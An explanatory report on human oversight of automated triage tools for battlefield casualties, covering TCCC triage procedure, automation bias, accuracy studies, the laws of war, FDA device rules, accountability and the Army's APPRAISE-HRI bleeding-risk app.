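# Human oversight of automated triage for battlefield casualties

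## How casualties are sorted under fire and where a machine can help

Triage is the sorting of casualties by how urgently they need treatment or evacuation when there is not enough care for all of them at once. On a battlefield, the first person to do this is usually a medic, a soldier who is trained in emergency care but is usually not a doctor, and who treats casualties at or near the place where they were hurt. Armies and research agencies are building tools to help, such as apps that estimate who is bleeding internally, robots that reach the wounded before a person can, and drones that examine them from the air. Human oversight of these tools concerns who makes the final decision, how the machine's output reaches that person, and what evidence justifies relying on it when there are only seconds to decide. All three depend heavily on what the medic is doing at the time.

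### One medic, several casualties

Allied forces widely use Tactical Combat Casualty Care (TCCC), a set of US-developed guidelines for treating casualties before they reach hospital, including under fire. A US military committee, CoTCCC, revises them. The current edition, *Tactical Combat Casualty Care (TCCC) Guidelines* (2026), divides care into three phases. In care under fire, the medic returns fire, gets the casualty behind cover if possible, and gives almost no treatment except a tourniquet for life-threatening bleeding from a limb. The tourniquet goes over the uniform, and as high on the limb as possible if the medic cannot see the wound. Tactical field care begins once the immediate threat has eased, and most triage happens in this phase. Tactical evacuation care covers the journey out and starts with a fresh assessment of every casualty.

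In tactical field care, the medic checks threats to life in a fixed order, remembered as MARCH: massive haemorrhage, airway, respiration, circulation, then hypothermia and head injury. Bleeding comes first because it causes most of the deaths that care could have prevented. In a 2012 study by Eastridge and colleagues, cited in the medical reference work StatPearls, haemorrhage accounted for 91% of potentially survivable battlefield deaths, airway obstruction for 7.9% and tension pneumothorax (air trapped in the chest, pressing on the lungs and heart) for 1.1%. Only 13.5% of the fatal bleeding was in the limbs. About two thirds was in the trunk, where a tourniquet cannot be applied and there may be little to see from outside.

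Medics do most of these checks by sight and touch rather than with instruments. To recognise shock from blood loss, the medic looks for a casualty who is confused or drowsy without a head injury, or whose pulse at the wrist is weak or missing. Advanced electronic monitoring is tenth on CoTCCC's list of steps, to be used if the equipment is available. The treatments take longer than the checks. A dressing packed into a wound needs at least three minutes of direct pressure, so the third casualty may die while the medic works through the whole list on the first.

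The committee's answer is to go round twice. Under CoTCCC's *Supplement A (Triage in TCCC) to TCCC Guidelines*, the first pass separates urgent casualties, who are "dying now" without an immediate life-saving intervention, from everyone else. A life-saving intervention is an urgent treatment that prevents an early death, such as a tourniquet, an airway or a blood transfusion, and the medic gives what he can as he goes. The second pass is slower and uses three categories:

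- Urgent: will survive only with immediate surgery, rapid resuscitation or other advanced treatment.
- Priority: a serious injury that needs surgery or advanced treatment, but can wait for it.
- Routine: a minor injury, or an expectant casualty, meaning one whom the medic does not expect to survive and for whom he keeps life-saving interventions to a minimum.

That last category is an awkward one. The rule files the expectant under routine, while the expanded guidance in the same document lists them separately and calls for comfort care and repeated triage. "Routine" can therefore mean a man with a broken finger or a man who is dying, and software that passes only the category up the chain will lose the difference. The categories also depend on more than the casualty's body. Someone bleeding into the abdomen is urgent while blood and a surgeon are within reach, and may be expectant when they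 are not. A sensor on the chest cannot register how many units of blood are left. (The laws of war add a constraint of their own, that only medical urgency may set the order of treatment.)

CoTCCC settled on so few categories because medics were not using more. In *Limitations of Triage in Military Mass Casualty Response*, Rush, Lauria and colleagues (2024) surveyed special operations medics about 29 mass-casualty events between 1996 and 2022. The median event had 15 casualties and three people giving care. Medics performed life-saving interventions in 27 events, but used four or more formal categories in only one, and coloured markers or formal algorithms in none. The exact proportions deserve little weight because the respondents were the researchers' acquaintances from elite units, and some were recalling events from long ago. The pattern is still strong enough to matter, and Remley, Shackelford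 and colleagues (2025) relied on similar case reviews when they argued for the two-pass rule in *Triage in Action*. A tool that sorts people into five colours would be built for a procedure that medics in the field have mostly ignored.

Sorting continues after the second pass. The *2025 Ranger Medic Handbook*, written for medics of the US Army Rangers, directs the medic to return to the urgent group after treating each of the other groups, then repeat the whole cycle until every casualty has left. Casualties move up or down a category as treatment works or fails. If there are only a few casualties and the rest are lightly hurt, the medic may treat one who would normally be classed as expectant.

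The medic records findings and treatment on the TCCC casualty card, DD Form 1380, which travels with the casualty. The times on the card affect later treatment. CoTCCC wants medics to replace a tourniquet with a dressing within two hours where that is safe, and not to remove one after six hours without close monitoring and a laboratory. Checking a tool's advice against what happened will require a record at least this good, and the person keeping it will have other duties at the time.

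### The decisions a tool might touch

"AI triage" could mean several quite different things. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026), a paper on military debates, argues that criticism of one type of system often does not apply to another, so people should specify which system they mean. For triage, it also helps to specify which decision is meant.

| Decision | What the medic does now | What a machine could do |
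|---|---|---|
| Finding casualties | Looks, listens, counts heads | Search the ground with a robot or drone |
| Measuring signs | Feels the wrist, watches the chest, asks a question | Read pulse, breathing and oxygen from sensors |
| Estimating risk | Guesses from the wound and the behaviour who is getting worse | Turn readings into a probability |
| Assigning a category | Calls the casualty urgent, priority or routine | Propose the category, or set it |
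| Choosing whom to treat | Kneels beside one casualty and not another | Rank the casualties, or send equipment to one |
| Choosing whom to evacuate | Puts people forward for the first vehicle or aircraft | Fill the places from a ranked list |

Mistakes become more serious and harder to catch further down the table. A medic can quickly check a doubtful pulse reading by hand, but if he treats the wrong casualty, the treatment takes up the time in which he might have noticed the mistake. Tools in the upper rows mostly offer decision support, meaning they give information or advice to a person who then decides. The lower rows also allow delegation, meaning the tool makes the decision.

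In *Automated Clinical Decision Support for Triage and Monitoring of Military Casualties*, Williams, Caldwell and colleagues asked a US Army panel of 12 triage specialists, over three rounds of surveys, what information an automated tool should use. The panel agreed strongly on heart rate and blood oxygen (91% each), weakly on blood pressure and breathing rate (64% each), and not at all on several composite scores of a patient's condition. It also noted that full automation is limited because some checks are manual, such as shaking a casualty and shouting to see whether he responds. Nine of the 12 were physicians and only one was a medic, paramedic or corpsman, so these are mostly the views of people who would not use the device on the battlefield. CoTCCC warns that blood-oxygen readings may be misleading when a casualty is in shock or very cold, and many of the casualties a tool most needs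 to identify are both.

### In, on and off the loop

Discussions of oversight usually describe three levels of human involvement. A human in the loop must approve each decision, while a human on the loop watches and can intervene. When the human is off the loop, the machine decides alone.

Suppose there are three casualties, one medic and one tourniquet. One man has a bullet wound in the upper arm and is shouting. Another lies quiet, with a thigh wound bleeding into the ground. The third has fragments in the belly, which a tourniquet can't treat. All three wear sensors, a small robot carries the tourniquet, and triage software ranks the thigh wound first.

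If the medic is in the loop, the robot waits until he approves the ranking or sends the tourniquet to the arm casualty instead. If he is on the loop, the robot leaves at once for the thigh casualty, where another soldier can apply the tourniquet, and the medic can call it back on the way. If he is off the loop, the robot delivers the tourniquet and he finds out afterwards.

Requiring the medic's approval is often the safe option, but it can delay treatment. If he is pressing a dressing into the belly casualty's other wound, he has no free hand for three minutes, and the request waits on a screen while the thigh bleeds. Supervision from on the loop avoids that delay, but if he cannot look at the screen, his silence counts as consent and he is in practice off the loop, even if the manual says otherwise. Any claim that a person can intervene should therefore address whether that person will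 have the time and attention to do it.

The position can also differ between decisions made by the same device. Nobody is likely to object if its sensors measure three pulses without human approval, but people are more likely to object if it allocates the only tourniquet that way.

### Two kinds of error, and one way of making them

Under-triage gives a casualty too low a priority and delays his care, while over-triage gives him too high a priority and uses up care that others need. In an ordinary ambulance service, over-triage mostly wastes money. *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents*, a review by Bazyar and colleagues (2022), cites earlier studies that treat 50% over-triage as acceptable but only 5% under-triage. That tolerance makes sense when there are staff and supplies to spare. If a medic has only one tourniquet, using it on a casualty who doesn't need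 it can let another bleed to death.

Now suppose that the sensor on the thigh casualty has slipped and the screen still shows his normal pulse from two minutes ago, so the system ranks the arm casualty first. The medic can see blood spreading under the thigh, but he follows the ranking and sends the tourniquet to the arm. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong, and researchers have measured it in experiments with clinicians. It matters for the choice between loops because it can lead a medic to tap "yes" every time, which makes his approval a formality.

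### How well people do without help

An imperfect triage tool can be worth carrying, but only if it improves on what responders manage alone. The most useful baseline comes from *Factors affecting the accuracy of prehospital triage application and prehospital scene time* (Carenzo, Gamberini and colleagues, 2024). The study analysed 13 full-scale civilian exercises that an Italian disaster-medicine centre ran between 2012 and 2022, with actors made up as casualties. Responders used START, a common civilian rule that sorts people into four colour-coded groups by whether they can walk, how they breathe, how quickly blood returns to a pressed fingertip and whether they follow commands. They sorted 83.6% of the 1,090 casualties correctly, over-triaged 12.6% and under-triaged 3.7%.

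Responders would probably do worse under fire. Each actor wore a card listing the vital signs, so nobody had to find a pulse through gloves in the dark. The responders were master's students in disaster medicine, or junior doctors and trainees who had taken a basic course. Carenzo and colleagues concede that the exercises may not have caused enough stress to hurt performance, though they add that real performance could also be better. "Correct" here means only that the responder's answer matched the rule's answer, not that the casualty would have lived.

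The error rate was 16.4% even though responders had all the information in writing. The suggested explanation is that they were swayed by signs on the cards that START does not use. Higher heart rates were associated with over-triage, with the relative risk rising roughly 13% for every ten extra beats a minute, and higher blood pressure was associated with under-triage. These data cannot settle whether upgrading a casualty with a racing heart is a mistake or good medicine that START fails to allow for. Either way, the result is a warning for anyone designing a display, especially one that includes heart rate, the other sign that the Army panel most wanted a tool to use. Sensors that show a medic more numbers will change his decisions, but not necessarily for the better.

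Devices should also be compared with manual triage on speed. *The Ten Second Triage Tool* (Park, Vassallo and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a British rule that needs no measured vital signs. Police, fire and ambulance crews with 30 minutes of training sorted 37 simulated casualties at about ten seconds each and got 80.3% right. Ambulance staff using the older rule, which relies on measured signs, took about 40 seconds per casualty and got 73% right in the one run where they used it alone; across all three runs with that rule, accuracy was 79.3%. In the run with only the older rule, the last casualty who needed a life-saving intervention waited 1,377 seconds for it, compared with 158 to 416 seconds in the runs with the quick rule. A single run gives only weak evidence of the size of that gap. Still, a device that takes 30 seconds to attach and warm up is slower than the quick rule, which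 takes about ten seconds and needs no battery.

Figures from real combat are scarcer. In a 2016 study from Afghanistan, Plackett, Nielsen and colleagues compared evacuation reports from the point of injury with the same patients' needs when they reached a forward surgical team. The triage categories were mostly accurate, with about 15% of cases over-triaged and 6% under-triaged, similar to the exercise results. But pulse, blood pressure and breathing rate at the point of injury did not correlate with the same measurements on arrival. Treatment on the way may explain this, since medics resuscitate towards a target. Even so, a risk estimate based on one early reading would soon be out of date.

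The military rules do much worse than the people when applied without human judgement. Vassallo, Smith and Wallis (2017), in *Major incident triage and the implementation of a new triage tool*, applied two rules to the records of 3,654 casualties whom British military teams treated between 2006 and 2013. Of the 1,738 who had received a life-saving intervention, the UK Military Sieve, the rule then in use, flagged 43.2% as top priority, and a revised rule called MPTT-24 flagged 66.7%.

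Vassallo and colleagues count under-triage as a share of those who needed urgent care, whereas in the exercise studies it is a share of everyone. The table below gives all the figures as a share of everyone, using the sensitivity and specificity that Vassallo and colleagues published.

| Source | Who or what did the sorting | Correct | Over-triage | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carenzo and colleagues | Responders using START, in exercises | 83.6% | 12.6% | 3.7% |
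| Park and colleagues | Responders using Ten Second Triage, in exercises | 80.3% | 13.1% | 6.2% |
| Vassallo and colleagues | UK Military Sieve, on combat records | 69.7% | 3.3% | 27.0% |
| Vassallo and colleagues | MPTT-24, on the same records | 68.4% | 15.8% | 15.8% |

The comparison is rough because the exercises used several categories and the records only two. The exercises also scored people's decisions against a rule, while Vassallo and colleagues scored rules against the treatment patients later received. In the two bottom rows, the old Sieve has slightly higher overall accuracy but misses about 400 more people who needed a life-saving intervention. A developer who reports only overall accuracy for a triage tool leaves out how many of these people it misses, which is what a medic most needs to know.

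Only 16.7% of the military cases had complete readings from before hospital, so Vassallo and colleagues had to use the first readings taken in hospital. Anyone who wants to train or test software on data from casualties in the field faces the same shortage.

### The case for automated help

Umlauf, Remley and colleagues (2025) make the military case for decision support tools in *Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems in Resource-Limited Environments to Save Lives*. They expect a future war against an equal or near-equal opponent to produce casualties at rates not seen since the Second World War and to disrupt evacuation. Medics would then hold more casualties for longer with fewer supplies, and would repeatedly have to make hard triage decisions. They stress the danger of moral injury, a lasting and impairing condition with emotional, social and spiritual effects. They argue that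 rest and a lighter workload can relieve exhaustion and burnout, but not moral injury. Decision support might spread scarce expertise and lower the risk of such injury.

Much of this is forecast and is worded that way. The large war is "likely", the disruption to evacuation is "anticipated", and the software "may" help. The two observations drawn from experience do not concern automated triage. One is that burnout among health workers during COVID-19 was associated with a wish to leave the profession, and the other is that remote advice from experts eases the stress of inexperienced providers.

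The argument from scarcity does not depend on the forecast. In the events that Rush and colleagues collected, the median number of casualties was already about five times the median number of people giving care. The argument from moral injury is much more speculative, and Umlauf and colleagues call for urgent research on it rather than claiming a result. Automated triage could instead make moral injury worse. A medic who has to approve a machine's ranking still has to choose who waits, and if he overrides the ranking and the casualty dies, he will know that it was right.

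## Who may decide: the laws of war, medical duty and device rules

The rules on wartime triage already apply to a medic who accepts or rejects a machine's ranking, although nobody wrote them with software in mind. The laws of war limit the reasons for treating one casualty before another. Medical ethics limits what a commander can order a medic to do, and device regulation determines what a manufacturer has to show before selling the tool. Only some of these rules depend on a person making the decision.

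### Which reasons count

The First Geneva Convention of 1949 protects wounded and sick soldiers in war on land. Its Article 12 forbids adverse distinctions based on sex, race, nationality, religion, political opinion or similar grounds, and allows "only urgent medical reasons" to justify priority in the order of treatment. Article 10 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on wars between states, also covers wounded civilians. It forbids any distinction on non-medical grounds and entitles the wounded to care "to the fullest extent practicable and with the least possible delay". The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers the same rule customary law, which binds states that have not ratified the treaty.

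An enemy soldier is therefore treated before a comrade if his wound is more urgent. According to the ICRC's legal casebook, priority may be based on medical reasons but not on nationality. Gillard (2026), in *Addressing the crisis of medical care in armed conflict*, defines the protected group as people who need medical care, whatever the severity, and who refrain from any act of hostility. A pulse sensor can help assess the first condition but not the second. A wounded man who is still firing his rifle falls outside the definition whatever his blood pressure, so somebody has to notice that he is firing.

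Neither treaty defines a medical reason. The ICRC's 1952 commentary on the Convention gives the example of a medical service with more wounded than it can handle, whose doctors first treat the patients for whom delay could be fatal or harmful. This example explains urgency but helps less with the expectant casualty, who may be closest to death and still has to wait. His poor chance of survival is part of his medical condition, so it can count as a medical reason even though it lowers his priority.

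Medics may also take scarce supplies into account. *Ethical Principles of Health Care in Times of Armed Conflict and Other Emergencies*, a code that the ICRC and several international health bodies adopted in 2015, permits distinctions between patients on the basis of "clinical need and available resources". The Protocol's phrase "fullest extent practicable" supports the same reading. A medic with one unit of blood may give it to the casualty it is most likely to save, but may not use the shortage as a reason to reserve it for his own side.

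Software could break this rule even if it has no field for nationality. Suppose an army issues sensors to its own soldiers and its ranking tool lists only casualties with readings. Enemy wounded and civilians would never appear. The tool would rank the listed casualties on purely medical grounds, but whether a casualty was listed would depend on which army's kit they were wearing. A simple remedy is to have the tool show a blank entry for each person without a sensor, so that the medic knows the list is incomplete. Developers could also build in such a bias deliberately, by tuning a machine to favour its user's own unit, as the section on DARPA's In the Moment programme discusses.

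### A human decision or a lawful result?

Article 12 governs the reasons for an order of treatment but does not specify who or what must work out that order. On the narrowest reading, a ranking that uses only medical facts is lawful even if no person looks at it. Medics already follow priorities that a committee, CoTCCC, fixed in advance, and nobody thinks the committee's absence from the battlefield makes the two-pass rule unlawful. The duty to treat with the least possible delay also supports this reading. A medic's approval is hard to defend as a legal safeguard if waiting for it delays a tourniquet by three minutes and the approval adds nothing to the decision.

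Lewis and Wiheba (2026), in *State Reliance on AI for Humanitarian Activities in Armed Conflict*, give reasons to want more than a lawful result. They start from the premise that the laws of war hold humans acting for a party to the conflict responsible, not machines. They then divide a legal duty into the mental tasks needed to perform it, such as assessing who is in need, and ask whether the responsible person can still exercise "cognitive agency" while relying on AI. That person must know the duty and try in good faith to fulfil it, and should also understand the tool's limits and be able to challenge its output instead of deferring to it.

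Their worked examples concern relief convoys and face recognition at aid distribution points, so applying the framework to triage is an extension. They suggest that officials establish whether a tool's output will serve as background information, a presumptive recommendation or the decisive assessment, and this distinction transfers well to triage. A screen showing three casualties' pulses gives background information. A ranking that takes effect unless the medic objects is a presumptive recommendation, but it becomes decisive when the medic is too busy to object.

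Lewis and Wiheba assume their premise without proving it, and even if it is right, it does not follow that a person has to approve each casualty's place in the queue. A senior medical officer who studied the tool, learned where it fails and restricted its use accordingly would also be a responsible human acting in good faith. But that officer cannot see the casualties, and a rule set in advance may work well for a bleeding limb but works badly for a man who became expectant because the blood supply ran out ten minutes ago.

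The treaties therefore seem to allow a machine to set the order of treatment, provided that its grounds are medical and someone can be held accountable for using it. The legal case for a human decision on the spot is strongest where the right order depends on facts the machine lacks. This is an inference from general rules, and Lewis and Wiheba decline to draw categorical conclusions about what states may do.

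### Medical ethics and military orders

A medic owes duties both to his patients and to his commander. The ICRC's *General protection of medical duties* (1987) is a commentary on Article 10 of Additional Protocol II, which covers civil wars. Article 16 of Protocol I is its counterpart for wars between states. Under Article 10, nobody may punish a person for medical work that accords with medical ethics, whoever benefits from it. Nobody may compel medical workers to act against those ethics or to refrain from acts that those ethics require. The ban on punishment covers administrative as well as criminal penalties. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law adds that nobody may require medical personnel to give priority to any person or group, and that only medical grounds justify treating patients differently.

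These protections matter when a medic is ordered to "follow the software". As long as the ranking rests on medical grounds, such an order resembles an order to use START, and the medic has no obvious ethical objection. But if he can see blood spreading under a man whom the software ranks second, the order would compel him to neglect the casualty in greater need. The same rule should protect him from discipline if he overrides the ranking, since the ICRC commentary recognises that medical ethics leaves doctors a wide margin of judgement.

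It is less clear how far down the ranks the protection extends. The commentary refers to people who do medical work professionally, such as doctors, nurses, midwives, pharmacists and medical students. A trained army medic fits that description reasonably well, but a rifleman who has had an hour's instruction on a triage app does not, even though he may depend on the app more than anyone.

Some writers dispute the principle of treating by medical need alone. *Caring for Compatriots*, an essay on military medicine, argues that military necessity can sometimes justify breaking international law or medical ethics, and that in some cases carers may treat soldiers according to who they are. On this account, military necessity puts the collective interest of a state or people above the interests of many individuals, as states also do when they conscript citizens and risk their lives. In 2017, Michael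 Gross similarly argued that forces may keep hospital beds empty for the casualties of future operations.

Even someone who accepts these arguments has reason to keep such choices out of the software. A commander who reserves beds can take legal advice, and others can hold him to account. If a developer builds the same preference into a ranking, the medic applies it without knowing that anyone chose it.

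### When software counts as a medical device

US device law addresses the narrower question of when a clinician's own review of the advice is enough to leave the software unregulated. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from device oversight by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's non-binding guidance, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, made a minor correction to one issued three weeks earlier. Software must meet all four of the exemption's criteria to qualify for it.

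| Criterion | What exempt software does | How a battlefield triage tool fares |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Avoids processing medical images, laboratory-test signals or patterns from sensors | Fails if it analyses a continuous pulse or oxygen reading; a single blood pressure typed in by hand is acceptable |
| Information | Displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms and guidelines | Passes if it uses only findings of that sort |
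| Output | Gives a health professional recommendations without directing care | A list of options passes; an instruction to treat one man first probably fails |
| Review | Lets the professional check the basis of the advice, so that he does not rely mainly on it | Fails if the decision is urgent |

The FDA's January revision moved urgency from the criterion on output to the criterion on review but left the overall approach unchanged, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The move clarifies the FDA's reasoning that a professional facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. Time pressure also increases automation bias, which can include failing to act because no prompt appeared.

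The FDA has never defined "time-critical", which Covington lists as an open question, but the agency's examples suggest what it means. Software that sorts patients with chronic low back pain into a single recommended course of care can escape enforcement, but software that does the same for acute back pain after trauma cannot, because the patient may need immediate treatment. The closest example to battlefield evacuation is a stroke tool that uses a radiologist's written findings to indicate whether to transfer the patient to a major stroke centre. Although it never processes the scan, it fails both the output and review criteria because it gives a specific and time-critical direction.

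A tool that helps a medic under pressure to rank casualties is therefore almost certain to be a medical device. The FDA does not accept human review as a sufficient safeguard when there is no time for it, so the case for the tool has to rest on evidence about the device itself. The agency does not forbid such tools or require a human to make the final decision. The next section describes the controls it attached to one bleeding-risk app. The exemption also covers only software for health care professionals, meaning people with a licence, registration or certificate to give care. A certified medic would probably qualify, but an untrained rifleman would not.

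People who have time to review advice may still review it poorly. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023), 32 physicians in Vienna read the records of 59 critically ill patients and estimated each patient's chance of survival in intensive care. The physicians then saw a computer's estimate and could revise their own. The researchers measured "weight on advice", the distance a physician moved divided by the distance between the first estimate and the computer's. The median was 0.33, equivalent to moving from 60% to 50% after seeing advice of 30%.

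For about half the patients, the display also showed which factors had supposedly driven the estimate. The median weight was 0.31 with that explanation and 0.35 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers later asked the physicians how much they had trusted each system, the median rating was 7 out of 10 for the one with explanations and 4 for the one without. The explanations did not justify any of this extra trust, because some of the factors were fictional and the researchers had generated the values at random.

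The experiment did not test a good explanation, and weight on advice does not measure whether a physician was right to move toward it. The physicians also had minutes for each patient, with a median of 198 seconds for the first and 152 for the last. Still, Laxar and colleagues give a reason to doubt that physicians will check advice just because they can see its basis. The FDA notes that developers may sometimes need usability testing to establish whether their design permits independent review. A tool whose safety depends on that review should always have such testing.

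### Military policy and the European exemption

Defence ministries promise, mostly in general terms, that people will remain responsible for military AI. Under principles that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2020, personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and stay responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. The department's Directive 3000.09 is more specific about human judgement, but it concerns the use of force by weapon systems and gives no guidance on allocating medical care. The department's AI strategy of January 2026 emphasises rapid adoption and contracts that permit any lawful use. Under such contracts, the permitted uses of AI in triage depend on what the law requires, which is uncertain.

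The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for clearly established human responsibility and defined means of human control throughout a system's life. It also expects the relevant people to understand the system's output. A 2024 directive, Joint Service Publication 936, turns the policy's principles into instructions for projects. Neither country's principles specify how long a person needs to exercise judgement. A project could comply on paper by naming the medic as the responsible human, without checking whether he can look at the screen.

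The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes systems for the triage of emergency patients as high-risk. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that a person can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the start of the high-risk duties. The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an app that only an army uses is exempt until a civilian ambulance service adopts it too. Armies can still adopt the Act's requirements voluntarily, and a developer who hopes to sell to both markets has a commercial reason to meet them.

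### Blame without time to check

In the tourniquet example, a slipped sensor led the software to rank the arm wound above the thigh wound. Suppose the medic has both hands on a dressing when the request for approval comes, and he says yes without looking round. The man with the thigh wound dies. An inquiry that looks for a human decision will find the medic's timestamped approval. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has called this sort of position a "moral crumple zone". Just as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system.

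We ordinarily blame people only if they could have known better and acted on it. This medic had perhaps two seconds, and the display did not show that the thigh casualty's pulse reading was two minutes old. Holding him answerable anyway might be justified as a way to make medics take more care, but that works only if they have attention to spare. If they don't, the threat of blame may make them more likely to follow the machine's ranking, because a medic who follows it can say so if a casualty dies, while one who overrides it has to defend himself alone.

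It is better to divide responsibility according to what each person could control. The developer should answer for a display that hid the stale reading. The FDA recommends that exempt software warn its user about missing, corrupted or unexpected data, and a regulated triage tool should do at least as much. The commander should answer for fielding the tool, for the training that came with it and for the approval procedure. If he requires a medic's approval in conditions where nobody can give it meaningfully, he is responsible for that failure. The medic remains responsible for what he could see and had time to act on, so he would deserve more blame if he had been looking at the blood when he gave his approval.

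The standard objection to dividing responsibility among several people is that none of them may end up responsible. The developer can cite the manual, the commander the regulator's clearance, and the medic the lack of time. Dividing responsibility can work only if the army assigns these duties in writing before it fields the tool and investigators can later reconstruct what each person knew.

### What a record would have to show

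One way to create such a record is to fill in the casualty card automatically. *Temporal Scene Understanding for Real-time DD Form 1380 Support*, by Whirlow, Austin and colleagues, describes a prototype that drafts entries from a camera worn by the medic. Software on a small local computer identifies hands and equipment in the video and tracks how they move relative to each other. For a tourniquet, it tracks five states, from no action to a completed application. One sample entry records a tourniquet on the right upper leg at 12:10:51, with 88% confidence. The medic or a trainer then reviews the entry, edits it if necessary and accepts it.

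The prototype could spare the medic some writing while treating casualties, but it is far from reliable enough. Its accuracy was 37.7%, compared with 25.3% for a baseline that relied on objects and motion. On a measure that gives rare and common categories equal weight, it scored 24.1%, compared with the baseline's 18.9%. Whirlow and colleagues correctly present the gain in accuracy as a 49% relative increase, but the system was still wrong more often than right. The confidence figures need a separate test of whether entries marked 88% are right about 88% of the time.

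Errors like these could hurt the medic the record ought to protect. If the card records a tourniquet at 12:20 when he applied it at 12:10, an inquiry will see a ten-minute delay that never happened. Asking him to approve every entry as it appears would give him another stream of prompts to accept without looking. It would make more sense for him to confirm the tourniquet times at handover, when the next carer needs them, and to check the rest against the video once the casualties have left.

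Even a perfect card would leave out much of what the inquiry into the thigh wound needs, because the prototype logs what the medic did and the dispute is about what the software advised. A fuller record would include the ranking shown on the screen, the age and quality of the readings behind it, and the time between the request for approval and the answer. A gap of two seconds is good evidence that nobody reviewed the ranking. It would direct the inquiry towards the person who designed the approval procedure, and a run of such gaps across many casualties could reveal the problem before anyone died because of it.

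Video creates a risk for the wounded. According to the ICRC commentary, before states negotiated Protocol II, medical bodies opposed any duty to report patients because the wounded might avoid treatment if they feared being reported. Protocol II protects medical confidentiality, but makes that protection subject to national law. A medic's camera could record the face, injuries and location of every enemy fighter he treats. An army that stores this footage to protect its medics would also have to withhold it from its own intelligence officers, or wounded enemies would have good reason to hide from the medics.

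## A bleeding-risk score on the medic's phone: APPRAISE-HRI

When a user has no time to check a tool's advice, the FDA wants evidence about the tool itself. The US Army has supplied such evidence for APPRAISE-HRI (Hemorrhage Risk Index), an Android app that uses heart rate and blood pressure to estimate whether an injured person is bleeding. The FDA cleared it on 5 April 2024. It was the first AI-enabled software from the Department of Defense to gain FDA clearance, according to *Vital Signs*, an Army magazine article (Lagasse, 2024). The Army's public summary of its application includes enough data to calculate how often the app is wrong and in which direction.

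### From the monitor to the screen

The app is most useful for casualties whose bleeding the medic cannot see. Medics have long known that blood loss speeds up the heart and lowers blood pressure. But pain and drugs also change these readings, and it is hard to weigh three shifting numbers by eye while treating somebody else. The app does the weighing in four steps:

1. A vital-signs monitor attached to the casualty measures heart rate, systolic blood pressure (the peak at each heartbeat) and diastolic pressure (the low point between beats), and sends them to the phone by Bluetooth. The app supports only one monitor, the ZOLL Propaq M.
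2. The first software module discards unreliable readings and checks that enough recent, valid data remain.
3. The second module puts the heart rate and the pulse pressure, which is the gap between the two blood pressures, into a linear regression model. The result is a score between 0 and 1.
4. The third module converts the score into level I (low risk of haemorrhage), II (average) or III (high).

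The phone shows the level beside the three raw readings and updates it every minute, according to Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes the FDA's letter and the Army's summary. Lagasse describes the modules.

A linear regression model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The developers chose the weights that best separated bleeding patients from others in past records. The model is very simple by the standards of current AI, and Jaques Reifman, who led the work, contrasts it with models that have a trillion parameters. This simplicity is useful because the same readings always produce the same score and an engineer can trace a bad score back to its inputs, though the medic sees only the inputs and the risk level.

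The developers spent longer cleaning the data than training the model. In an air ambulance, vibration and handling can produce impossible heart rates, which software can discard. False readings that look normal are harder to catch. A filter that looks only for impossible values would miss a stale but normal pulse, like the one in the tourniquet example. The app's check that data are recent should help, provided the screen goes blank when the check fails instead of still showing the last risk level.

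The app is too slow for the first pass through a group of casualties. The US Army Medical Research and Development Command (MRDC), the developers' parent organisation, says in *FDA Clears First AI Software for Hemorrhage Triage of Combat Casualties* that the app can produce a risk level within 10 minutes. A responder using the British ten-second rule could sort dozens of people in that time. MRDC presents the app mainly as a tool for prolonged field care, when evacuation is late and supplies are short, which suits its speed better.

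The medic also has to decide which casualties to connect to a monitor, since a team is unlikely to carry one for everyone in a large event. If there is only one monitor, choosing the man with belly wounds over the quiet man beside him is already a triage decision, and the medic makes it without the app's help.

### What the FDA cleared

The clearance covers screening US service members for haemorrhage after an injury. The app is meant to help military health care providers separate casualties who need immediate attention and emergency evacuation from those who may not be at risk of bleeding. Its stated purpose is to give the provider "situational awareness", and it is "not intended to diagnose or direct treatment".

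These two parts of the cleared use are hard to keep apart in practice, because triage consists mostly of separating the people who need evacuation from the rest. The wording makes sense if the app contributes one estimate and the medic assigns the category after considering the wound, the casualty's behaviour and the supplies left. But the software cannot make him do this. If he sends every level III casualty to the helicopter first without considering anything else, he has delegated the decision to the app, regardless of how the label describes it.

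In US law the app is a Class II device, so its maker must meet general rules on matters like manufacturing quality, plus "special controls" that the FDA writes for each type of device. Its type is the "adjunctive hemodynamic indicator with decision point", which is software that monitors the circulation and notifies the user at a clinically meaningful moment. "Adjunctive" means that the user must also consider other information. The main controls, and the Army's response to them, were as follows.

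| What the special controls require | What the Army supplied |
|---|---|
| An analysis of hazards, including poor sensor data and user error | A risk analysis, software tests and support for a single monitor |
| Validation on data independent of those used to build the model | Records of 5,895 further patients from nine sites |
| Clinical data representative of the people the device is for | Adult trauma patients aged 18 to 90 |
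| Usability testing, to show that users are unlikely to misread the output | A study with Army medics |
| Labelling that explains the output, lists what may distort it and warns that its use is adjunctive | Instructions for use, with training before a medic first uses the app |

The third row is the weakest match, because the app is for soldiers and the evidence comes from a general trauma population.

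These controls put most of the burden on the maker, before the app reaches a medic. They do not require the medic to approve anything or to record why he disagreed with the app. Only the warning about adjunctive use concerns how he reaches a decision, and its effect depends on whether he remembers it under pressure.

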